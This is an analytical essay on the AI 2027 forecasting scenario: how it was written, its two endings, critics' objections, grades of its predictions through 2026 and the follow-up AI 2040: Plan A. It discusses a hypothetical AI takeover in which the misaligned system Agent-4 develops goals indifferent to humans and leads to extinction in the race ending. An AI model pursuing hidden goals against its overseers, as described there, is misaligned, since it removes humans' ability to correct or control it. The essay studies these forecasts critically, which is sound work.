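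According to Lifland, these models shaped only part of the story. The team finished much of the computing forecast early and put it straight into the scenario. For the AI's goals, they listed the possibilities and wrote in the one they thought most likely. The timing models came later and influenced the spacing of the milestones. Otherwise they mainly served to explain reasoning the team had already used, because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. When the writing began, the overall date was close to Kokotajlo's median estimate.

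A model built to explain a date already in the text supports that date less than a model whose result could have changed the story, though the date may still be right. The supplements' agreement with the plot is therefore weak evidence for the timing, and readers can test it better by examining the trend and the assumptions in the supplements.

Choosing the most likely next event at every step also distorts the scenario as a whole. Lifland gave an example in which something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of at least one such event over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A story built from monthly best guesses would include none, so it would be less eventful than the world it is meant to predict. The team tried to compromise, and Lifland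 thinks in hindsight that it probably should have included more strange events, though he noted that each one gives critics an unlikely detail to attack.

AI 2027 based its forecast for the years up to 2026 largely on extrapolated trends and warned that what follows is much less predictable. It said the leap in capability during 2027 might plausibly go five times slower or faster than described. It compared forecasting events after the vote to guessing the moves of a much better chess player.

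### "Not a recommendation or exhortation"

AI 2027 states its purpose more clearly than most scenarios do. Near the top of the page, it says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that "Our goal is predictive accuracy." A footnote adds that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The AI Futures Project "emphatically" denies doing this, because "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass!"

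The denial is credible, since someone who describes a future in order to bring it about does not usually describe human extinction. But it covers only one way of mixing prediction with persuasion. A writer can also describe a future so that people will prevent it, and such a writer would also hope that it does not happen. Under the IPCC's broad definition, in which normative scenarios include bad futures to avoid, a sincere warning of this kind could be both a forecast and a recommendation.

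The authors also say they want to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures". They promised thousands of dollars in prizes for rival scenarios and hoped for criticism from people more optimistic than themselves. In the interview, Lifland said the team wrote the scenario mainly because plenty of people claimed that AI might take over, but few had worked through how it would happen in a way the team found plausible. A concrete story would give critics something definite to dispute and help people who agreed with it decide what to work on.

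Lifland then described an aim closer to persuasion. He said scenarios are a good way to reach a wide audience because a story "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and people are more likely to finish it. He thinks the team hoped for this effect and largely got it. The team therefore chose the form partly for its effect on readers, which need not conflict with accuracy, since a writer can believe a forecast and also want it to move people.

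### What the second ending is for

The authors wrote the race ending first and say they weren't trying to reach any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending to also show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In a footnote, they admit that this was harder because they were "trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult position. So they wrote the race ending by predicting what would happen, and the slowdown ending by choosing a result and looking for a path to it. Planners write normative scenarios in the second way, although here the authors don't recommend the path they found.

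AI 2027 does not claim that its two endings are equally likely. The team based the race ending on what seemed most plausible to them, and the slowdown ending on what would most likely lead to humans remaining in control. When Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Lifland that the team considered the race ending more likely, Lifland did not dispute this and said they found both outcomes plausible.

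The slowdown ending is meant to show how a good outcome would probably come about, but because it is printed beside the race ending, readers can easily mistake it for a forecast of what slowing down would bring. In an invented example, 100 worlds reach the vote in October 2027. The committee slows down in 40 of them, and things go well in 10 of those. It races in the other 60, and things go well in 3. Since 10 of the 13 good outcomes follow a slowdown, an author who wants to show how things might go well should write about one, even though 30 of the 40 slowdowns end badly.

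In the same interview, Lifland gave further reasons for including it. He said that the exercise showed the team which decisions mattered most, that readers given only one ending might have thought the team more certain of doom than it was, and that two endings would appeal to a wider range of people. Seeking wider appeal also helped accuracy here, since an extinction story alone would have misrepresented what the team believed.

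The team also tried for some time to write a slowdown in which humanity had more than two or three months to solve the problem, but could not make one seem realistic. Lifland sees this as a lesson about how hard the geopolitics would be. The failure is fair evidence about a slowdown that begins in October 2027 with a rival two months behind, but much weaker evidence about one that begins years earlier, which the shared premises of the two endings rule out.

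### Whether the authors endorse the slowdown

In a box headed "The slowdown ending is not a recommendation", placed just before readers choose an ending, the AI Futures Project says it rejects many of the choices made in both branches. It does endorse the vote to slow down, which it thinks is better than choosing to race. After the slowdown ending, it repeats that the scenario is a forecast and adds that the ending "makes optimistic technical alignment assumptions". The ending shows how humanity might "muddle through", with luck and with virtuous people winning power struggles.

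So the authors take a side on the decision that divides the two stories but decline to defend what happens next. The distinction is coherent but easy to miss. The AI Futures Project's short summary of the scenario omits the warning. It describes one ending in which everybody dies and another in which "a new age dawns", separated by a decision to slow down, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the second ending is the authors' plan.

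The authors anticipated this and promised that their real policy recommendations would be quite different, linking to an opinion article as a preview. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the later plan openly recommends an international deal that would spread the same development over many years, perhaps a decade. Anyone who took the four-month slowdown for the authors' policy would have badly underestimated how much delay they wanted.

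The authors also think Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be working towards something like the slowdown ending, and they ask both companies to write a ten-page scenario of what success would look like. In a note, they write that private conversations have led them to believe that most people at the leading companies are arguably aiming for something closer to the race ending, and that these people expect it to turn out well because they think their AI won't develop the wrong goals. This is hearsay that readers can't check.

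### Critics who find it too hopeful

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned that superintelligence could be fatal, broadly accepts the forecast. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which represents only his own views, he complains that coverage of the scenario buried its main point, that its authors see a strong chance of human extinction within about six years, a view he shares.

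Harms considers the race ending "the only realistic path presented" and thinks the slowdown ending needs "wildly optimistic miracles". He doesn't object to exercises in hope, and has written one himself, but he wants authors to label them as such. He accepts that the authors did not intend the slowdown to be realistic, and suspects only that he finds it even less realistic than they do.

The two sides agree on much of this. Lifland agreed in his interview that humanity gets luckier than it should in the good ending, and said that he and his co-authors would all accept at least that the people in it could not be confident of success. The remaining disagreement is about labelling. AI 2027 calls both endings a forecast and puts its doubts in boxes, whereas Harms would prefer that readers approach the slowdown as hope from the beginning. Harms has the stronger argument, because a writer who starts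 from the desired result and works towards it is not forecasting, even if every step is as plausible as the writer can make it.

Harms also objects to the part of the plot that both endings share. He thinks OpenBrain's lead is unrealistic because the main American companies were already close together, and researchers who change jobs or talk at parties carry ideas between them. He doubts that China would use up its spies to steal Agent-2, and he expects the American government to behave less sensibly than *AI 2027* assumes. AI Futures Project's later scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), moves closer to his view of OpenBrain's lead by giving the company two competitors only one month behind. It also drops the earlier assumption that OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 on learning that it is misaligned.

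Harms also argues that if humanity needs a long delay to survive, people should push hard for one, noting that nobody involved is certain that transformative AI will arrive within twenty years. He held strong views before he read the scenario, so his conclusion can't be credited to it. Still, his essay shows how easily someone who accepts the forecast can come to want a slowdown.

### A scare story or a sales pitch

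AI 2027 is open to the charge of being a scare story, because its race ending finishes in human extinction and a gifted popular writer made it gripping. The authors anticipated the charge of hype and deny any wish to promote AI, but a better test is whether they chose the more frightening option wherever they were unsure. They did so when they made Agent-4 indifferent to people, since a note calls it "quite plausible" that the AI would care about humans to some extent. They chose the less frightening option when they let the researchers catch Agent-4 and when they gave it no wish to escape its data centre. However, Agent-4's indifference is the choice that decides whether humanity survives, and neither ending shows what would happen if the AI did care about people.

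Another critic argues that AI 2027 reflects AI companies' interests. The forum post *se gyges response to ai 2027* presents this objection with replies from a commenter, S.K. The critic says that most of the scenario's shakiest assumptions would be worth at least a hundred billion dollars to OpenAI if they were true. The critic adds that people seeking investment have good reason to make such assumptions sound convincing, and that well-meaning people surrounded by them may stop noticing that they are assumptions. S.K. responds by citing a footnote in AI 2027 and pointing out that Kokotajlo left OpenAI over safety concerns. The critic replies that leaving shows Kokotajlo disagreed with the company about something serious, but he could still have taken most of his picture of AI from it.

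The critic is right that the footnote doesn't answer this, because the authors could be sincere and still have inherited a slanted picture. The scenario's opening also lends the point some support. It cites predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that human-level AI would arrive within five years, and it lists experience at OpenAI among the things that informed the forecast.

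But an incentive to believe a claim is not evidence against it. The assumption that AI would quickly take on longer tasks rests partly on METR's measurements, which anyone can dispute on their merits. A pitch to investors would also be unlikely to show a leading company's executives ignoring their own safety staff until its product destroys humanity. The more likely problem is that some readers will accept the scenario's claims about AI's enormous power and discount its warnings about danger, and neither the authors' motives nor their disclaimers can prevent this.

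### What readers took from it

AI 2027 reached readers well beyond the people who follow AI research. Lifland said that "lots of people read it", and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent researchers in the field, recommended it in a quotation on its website. Bengio's praise does not address its stated goal. He values the work much as one would value an exploratory scenario, saying that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of writing can draw attention to important questions and illustrate emerging risks.

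The best-known reader of AI 2027 was J. D. Vance, the American vice president, who told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the United States could pause AI development if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. In the scenario, the executives who want to keep using Agent-4 make the same argument to the Oversight Committee, and in the race ending they prevail. The interview shows that a reader can take the story seriously and still be drawn to the choice it presents as wrong. It is unclear from the interview whether the scenario influenced Vance or he already thought this way.

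Beside the summary, the AI Futures Project lists eight "takeaways", which encourage readers to draw general lessons. Some are cautious and link to research, such as the claim that AI "might" develop unintended goals. Others are stated flatly, such as the claim that an international race towards superintelligence "will lead to cutting corners on safety", which is supported by the fact that this happens in AI 2027. The plot can show how a race might have that effect, but it can't show that a race will, because the authors decided what would happen in it. The Centre for Future Generations made the same mistake in its press release, when it presented a pattern in its own stories as a fact about the future.

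A forecast can persuade readers even if it was written to predict, and the authors' account of how they wrote AI 2027 gives good reason to believe they meant to predict. They wrote forward from the present without choosing the first ending in advance, and they published numbers that could prove wrong, including a forecast that agents would score 65% on a test of basic computer tasks in 2025. Alexander's rewriting changed the forecast's style more than its claims. The takeaways are harder to defend as prediction, because in them the authors tell readers what to learn from a story whose events they chose.

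## How AI 2027's predictions have fared

AI 2027 contains enough dates and numbers that readers can check it against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, compared it with events through 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

### How the authors graded themselves

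They score each prediction with a "pace of progress" multiplier, which is 1 if the world kept up with the scenario and 0.5 if it moved half as fast. As an invented example, if a company's sales rise by $10 billion in six months in the scenario but take a year to rise that much in reality, the pace is 0.5.

Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 15 numerical predictions, grouped them into categories, and averaged across the categories, which gave overall results between 58% and 66%. When they weighted all 15 predictions equally, the mean rose to 75% and the median to 84%, because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. They prefer the lower figure because their main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and they can track capability directly. That is a fair reason, and the choice made their forecast look worse. Still,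 a figure such as 65% depends on how the predictions are weighted.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and the start of the final takeoff in January 2027 become 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The same adjustment moves superintelligence to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in training runs and in the number of researchers, and arrived at a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

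### What held and what missed

AI 2027's revenue prediction held up well. It predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion. Its predictions about AI agents also held up well. It described agents as impressive in demonstrations, unreliable in practice and slow to win ordinary users, while specialised coding agents quietly changed programmers' work. OpenAI's general-purpose agent did struggle to find users, and Anthropic's coding agent had reached an annual revenue rate of over $500 million by September 2025. The predictions about agents were less precise than the one about revenue, so they were easier to get right.

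The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI 2027 also predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its authors now put the gap at zero to two months, which supports Max Harms's objection to that part of the plot.

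The most important missed prediction concerns uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, because the whole takeoff depends on it. Uplift scored 17%. A reviewer on the blog Second Thoughts took this to mean that uplift had reached 17% of the predicted level, but Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this was a misreading. They had overestimated uplift in early 2025, before METR published a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore close to their original estimate for the beginning of the year.

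Suppose, for illustration, that forecasters believe AI speeds up research by 10% in April and predict 20% by December. They later decide that the April figure was really 2% and the December figure 11%. Uplift then grew by one point of the predicted ten if measured from the original April figure, but by nine if measured from the corrected one. Kokotajlo defends the forecast by arguing that uplift rose about as fast as he expected, but from a lower starting point. This makes the miss less damaging to the forecast, though a lower starting point still means a later takeoff. In the discussion below the grades, the AI Futures Project writers added that they are very unsure of the absolute level of uplift, which nobody can observe directly.

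### Grades from other people

*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier outside check from autumn 2025, found progress about one month behind the scenario. Roughly six months had passed, so progress was running at about 83% of the scenario's pace, well above the authors' own figure for the full year. The two comparisons cover different predictions, so the gap doesn't show that progress slowed in the last months of 2025.

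The reviewer on Second Thoughts was more sceptical. He argued that the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weak evidence of what AI can do in real work. Kokotajlo replied that revenue is good evidence of this, and that by then revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The reviewer agreed that the revenue was extraordinary for so young a technology, but thought it low for systems as capable as the benchmarks implied, as one would expect if companies find AI hard to put to use.

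A commenter there raised a more basic problem. AI 2027 tells two stories, one in which AI improves along familiar lines until early 2027 and another in which it then leaps ahead, and accurate predictions in the first are little evidence for the second. AI 2027 had conceded much of this in its warning about the years after 2026. The February grades cover less than nine months of the first story.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam used newer evidence from inside AI companies, including how long a task OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% reliability in the company's real research. Between June and October 2026, this length grew far more slowly than AI 2027's forecast or an extension of METR's trend would suggest. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. His data come mostly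 from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had released nothing as detailed, but the strongest evidence for rapid progress comes from Anthropic.

### The year in the title

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the scenario on its publication day in April 2025, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the project. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning about a four-in-five chance that events would go more slowly. Many readers still took the title to mean that the authors expected superintelligence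 in 2027.

The scenario's website called the story a "best guess", and few readers would infer from this that its authors thought a later date more likely than not. They had disclosed this from the start, but not where most readers would see it. On 22 November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to the site saying that 2027 had been the modal year and that the medians were "somewhat longer". By then the scenario had been online for more than seven months, and J. D. Vance had said six months earlier that he had read it.

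### The curve behind the dates

In 2025 the pseudonymous critic titotal attacked the model behind the scenario's dates. One of the model's methods extrapolated METR's measurements of AI's time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete with a given reliability. It allowed for the horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The critic objected that there were too few measurements to establish this growth pattern, and that assuming it makes the result barely depend on how capable AI is today.

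As a simplified example, suppose an AI system needs a horizon of about 1,000 hours to automate coding, and the next doubling of its horizon will take four months.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | If every doubling takes four months | If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 | 40 months | 26 months |
| 3.5 seconds | 20 | 80 months | 35 months |

If the time horizon doubles every four months, starting from a system a thousand times less capable delays the predicted date by 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the delay is only nine months. The shrinking doubling times also add up to a fixed total, 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite wherever it began. The predicted date therefore depends mainly on the assumed rate of shrinkage and the length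 of the next doubling.

The case for such a curve has some merit. An AI system that could do any job a person can do, however long, would have no finite horizon, so the curve must bend upwards before that point. But a modeller can't infer from this when the bend starts or how sharp it is. Lifland accepted some of titotal's criticisms and corrected the model, but continued to defend faster-than-exponential growth. Another blogger, nostalgebraist, concluded that anyone who rejected the arguments for a near-term intelligence explosion before seeing the model would still reject them afterwards. That seems right, and it fits Lifland's account of the models as mainly a way to explain reasoning the team had already used.

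One of the team's graphs also contained an error that made the predicted growth look faster than the model's central result. In the February grading, METR's measurements rose at 0.66 times the pace of the published line but 1.04 times the pace of a corrected one. Readers who relied on the published graph would have wrongly concluded that progress was well behind the model's forecast.

The authors replaced the model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the authors now expected AI to help less with research before that point. The new model still relied on METR's horizons. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to fully automated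 coding, or whether any finite one would, and people who disagree about the curve's shape get vastly different dates. This was close to titotal's complaint.

They introduced two other methods, based on revenue and on coding uplift, and prefer the second, which tracks how quickly the gain from AI doubles. If AI now makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and successive doublings take the speed to 2, 3 and 5 times. This method avoids the question of what an infinite horizon means. But it depends heavily on programmers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which METR's trial had given reason to distrust.

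The change of model also makes AI 2027's pace harder to determine. Under the old model, AI progressing at that pace would have an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. Under the new one, a trajectory built to match the scenario reaches about a year by then. A horizon of two months would therefore be ahead of schedule under the old model and behind under the new one.

### Later, then sooner

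The December revision led to many news stories saying that Kokotajlo had backed down. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on the Guardian, said in its headline that he had changed his mind. In Croatia, tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* asked whether the AI apocalypse had been postponed. Both reported that the authors now expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence around 2034.

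These stories compared a modal (single most likely) year with later forecasts that were closer to medians. HotNews.ro quoted Kokotajlo as saying that things were going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. tportal's version included his next sentence, in which he said that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and had since lengthened a little. Measured from those timelines, the retreat was smaller than the several years the stories suggested.

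On 27 January 2026 the authors published a correction. According to *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, Longterm Wiki's summary of the post, they stressed that they had never been confident that AGI, or human-level AI, would arrive in 2027. The press had misread them, but the title *AI 2027* and their delay in explaining it on the site made the mistake easy to make.

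The AI Futures Project's forecasts then moved the other way. It subtitled its April 2026 update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" The table shows the main changes, but its rows don't form a single series because the milestones differ. A "superhuman AI researcher" is a system so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best team without AI.

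| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion: modal year 2027, Kokotajlo's median 2028, other authors later |
| December 2025 | Full coding automation three to five years later than under the old model |
| February 2026 | Full coding automation: Kokotajlo's median 2029, Lifland's early 2030s |
| August 2026 | Timelines slightly shorter; Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
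| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 |

### The November 2026 reversal

The last change was by far the most abrupt. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in 2027, as in the scenario, which has one in August. Lifland's own median had been about 2030. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The authors' forecasts were now closer to the year in the scenario's title than when they published it.

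The main cause was a METR report on Anthropic, released five days earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by 1.7, which put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. Nine months earlier, uplift had been their worst score. Even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large acceleration by that month.

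They then extrapolated in several ways. Simple extensions of recent trends gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This second method deserves less weight because it keeps the rare runs in which a model that had just failed happened to be right, and assumes that the rest of the model is sound in those runs. The authors offered several explanations for the model's failure but reached no firm conclusion.

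The evidence is also hard to check. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Some critics doubt that METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. If the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 weakens considerably.

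Tadepalli largely confirmed METR's findings in an earlier article, but became uneasy with the conclusions people drew from them, as explained in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Many sceptics accept that this automation may come soon but doubt the next step, because AI might need data from other fields that automated researchers can't quickly collect. METR's report doesn't address that question. Tadepalli also thinks that more computing power for experiments probably explains part of Anthropic's acceleration. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi thought the authors' change was in the right direction but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He added that much of the evidence had been visible for months, so people who were suddenly alarmed had mostly been slow to notice.

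### What the errors say about motive

Up to the end of 2025, AI 2027 mostly erred by predicting faster progress than occurred. Such errors could come from an author who wanted to frighten people into action, an honest forecaster who was too impressed by recent progress, or someone who deliberately set the story in the modal year, which usually comes before the median. The direction of the errors doesn't show which explanation is right.

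If Kokotajlo expected the takeoff a year later than the scenario shows it, he expected the scenario's 21 months before takeoff to last about 33. That implies progress at 21 ÷ 33, or 64%, of the scenario's pace, almost exactly the grade the scenario received. The match is partly luck, because the calculation spreads the delay evenly over the whole period, and Kokotajlo might have expected most of it to come late. The authors also say that their timelines lengthened during 2025, so events fell somewhat short of their expectations. But the median that Alexander disclosed at launch already implied much of the shortfall.

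AI 2027's misses seem to be ordinary forecasting errors, since other forecasters made similar or larger ones. Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. AI 2027 made a similar mistake on the benchmark but came much closer on revenue. However, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts. Some of the survey's respondents may therefore have shared the beliefs behind AI 2027, and the same bias, without any wish to persuade.

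The way the authors graded and revised their forecasts suggests that advocacy did not drive the numbers. They chose the less flattering average when grading their own predictions, and in December 2025 they published a model that pushed their dates back by years, which was awkward for people who wanted governments to act soon. Naam, who thinks their forecasts are badly wrong, calls the people at such organisations honest.

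Some evidence does suggest that the forecast was slanted. An error in one graph exaggerated the speed of AI progress, and the authors kept the year in the title partly for convenience. In November 2026 they took five days to revise their forecasts based on a heavily redacted report, and they called for an industry-wide pause in the same opening passage that announced the revision. Anyone who sincerely expected a superhuman AI researcher within a year would also call for a pause, so the call alone is not evidence that they slanted the forecast.

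Better evidence would come from probabilities that each author wrote down privately before publication, which could show whether the published story predicted faster progress than they expected. Giving the same METR report to skilled forecasters with no stake in AI policy would also help, by showing whether they change their forecasts as much as the authors did. Outsiders can watch how the authors respond to evidence of slow progress, such as Naam's figures from OpenAI. If the authors change their forecasts within days of reports of acceleration but take months to respond to equally good reports of delay, readers would have reason to suspect a bias, conscious or not.

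## AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario written as a recommendation

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, calls the group's AI 2027 a "descriptive forecast" and its next scenario "prescriptive", a story showing roughly how the US government should act while AI takes off.

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development under mutual inspection, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen led the project, with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo as co-authors. In its launch post, *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project calls the plan "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

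### How scenario scrutiny works

The AI Futures Project tests a policy by trying to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. It thinks many proposals for advanced AI fail this test.

The writer first turns the proposal into specific actions by specific people at specific times. Some proposals fail at this step. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AI may find that they have no idea what it would involve. The writer then puts the policy into a scenario and keeps asking what happens next, checking at each step whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what serves it best given what the others are doing. If a country could gain by cheating on a treaty and get away with it, the story must show it cheating or explain why it doesn't. Finally, the writer changes the assumptions, supposing,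 for example, that AI is much harder to control than expected or that a chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator.

One of the team's examples is liability law, which would make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Suppose Congress passes such a law in 2026 and events then follow AI 2027 until OpenBrain has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. If OpenBrain continues, it may lose control of Agent-4, and after an AI takeover there would be no courts left to award damages. If it stops, it gives up its lead to China. The law may have prevented some reckless public releases earlier, but OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally, and the threat of a lawsuit hardly affects its decision.

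The result depends on the future the writer chose. Someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI will picture a world in which victims, courts and companies all survive, so liability could work well. The AI Futures Project accepts this and thinks it useful, because people can then debate which future is more likely. It also accepts that a modest policy needn't solve the whole problem. For such a policy, it suggests looking for a story in which the policy does matter, then asking how likely that story is and how much the writer had to change the default future to reach it.

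According to the team, a proposal that can't pass this test is in trouble, but one that passes has only met a minimum standard. The team also warns that writing a story in detail can make its author overestimate how likely the story is.

### From a 2029 deal to superintelligence in 2040

Kokotajlo summarised the plan as four principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours recorded in late July 2026. The countries buy time by banning an intelligence explosion. They publish everything that happens in the data centres that train frontier AI, while those that serve customers stay private. They let other companies and countries catch up so that nobody has a monopoly. They make progress reversible in case the deal collapses.

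Reversibility depends on a threat that AI 2040: Plan A calls mutually assured compute destruction. The United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival can destroy them without attacking the owner's home territory. The chips also stop working unless the rival keeps sending encrypted permission.

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
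| 2027–2028 | Congress passes a modest transparency law, and AI dominates the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal and halt AI development for about six months while they set up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capability in step, mostly by adding computing power |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI as good as the best human experts and put it to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI the goals its makers intend |
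| 2040 | Governments hand a few final powers, such as control of nuclear weapons, to AI systems they have come to trust, and superintelligence follows |

"AI 2040: Plan A" calls its scenario a slowdown because AI could otherwise advance much faster, but the pace is still extremely fast by ordinary standards. The economy nearly doubles each year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid work. The government supports the rest through a citizens' dividend, which starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

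### Assumptions, predictions and estimates

Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals "still have to behave in believable ways". The American president proposes the deal because the authors decided he would. Kokotajlo made the same point to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, in August 2026, saying that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

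When 80,000 Hours asked Kokotajlo which parts were recommendations, he answered that everything is a prediction except the main recommendations. This leaves it unclear whether many American decisions in the scenario are predictions, such as keeping the deal through the elections of 2032 and 2036 and voting for an enormous dividend. On Alexander's account, these good choices are simply stipulated, while on Kokotajlo's they are forecasts of what would follow once the government adopted the recommendations. "AI 2040: Plan A" does attribute the choices to trustworthy AI advisers that help voters and politicians see where each policy leads, but Alexander calls this part of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy".

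Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he felt "a bit bad" about the confusion. The team had noticed the problem before publication and wrote a supplement, *Plan A assumptions*, to separate recommendations from predictions. He thought they could have done more by delaying the launch.

Plan A argues for China's agreement rather than assuming it. Chinese leaders, it says, share American fears about losing control and are also behind, so an enforced tie would suit them. In a discussion of the scenario where members of the AI Futures Project answered questions, a commenter objected that this treats China as one person. Plan A models the American president, Congress and companies separately, but it doesn't explain why Xi Jinping and his circle would accept a deal that enriches ordinary Chinese people and weakens their own hold on power. One reply was that losing the race to the United States would endanger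 those leaders more. That is a good answer if the leaders believe such a race is under way. But the person who replied also conceded that Beijing seems to regard AI as merely an important economic and military technology, and even a wise American president can't change that view just by deciding to.

Other parts of the plan rest on calculations. *AI 2040: Plan A* estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips, since most are in giant data centres and sales records would lead to many of the others. It assumes that a cheating government hides the remaining 1.5% and uses them to build dangerous AI in secret, and calculates that this project would need rather more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The deal in the story lasts about eleven years, so the margin is thin. If inspectors found only 90% of the chips, a cheating government could hide nearly seven times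 as many.

The scenario's date for superintelligence without a deal, 2030, is also an estimate. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 was Larsen's median and that he himself expected superintelligence sooner. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, but the deal in the scenario begins in 2029. So when the scenario came out, he thought there was about an even chance that the deal would come too late.

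Kokotajlo told both interviewers that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then inviting China to do the same. He now thinks this order is more plausible and a better strategy, partly because an American president who had already accepted sacrifices at home would be more convincing to the Chinese government.

### The odds of Plan A

According to 80,000 Hours' summary of its interview, the authors put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Kokotajlo gave a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens. Combining these figures gives a chance of about 4% (0.05 × 0.85) to 17% (0.20 × 0.85) that the world follows something like Plan A and avoids catastrophe.

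Lawfare introduced its August interview with Kokotajlo by saying that he had already changed his view of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. He said he was very encouraged that, since publication, a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a petition, which OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed. In his words, it said that governments should be able to slow AI development and should coordinate this internationally. He still thought that a major deal with China was unlikely, and that total research transparency was probably the least likely part of the plan.

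A plan with a 15% chance of catastrophe can be a sensible recommendation if the alternatives are worse. Kokotajlo thinks that if the present race continues, humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. But the low odds of adoption also matter to anyone deciding what to work for. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 55% without any new policy and 15% under Plan A, and campaigning for Plan A raises its chance of adoption by ten percentage points. The campaign would reduce the risk by four percentage points (0.10 × 40). A campaign with a 50% chance of passing a modest domestic law that cuts the risk by ten points would reduce it by five.

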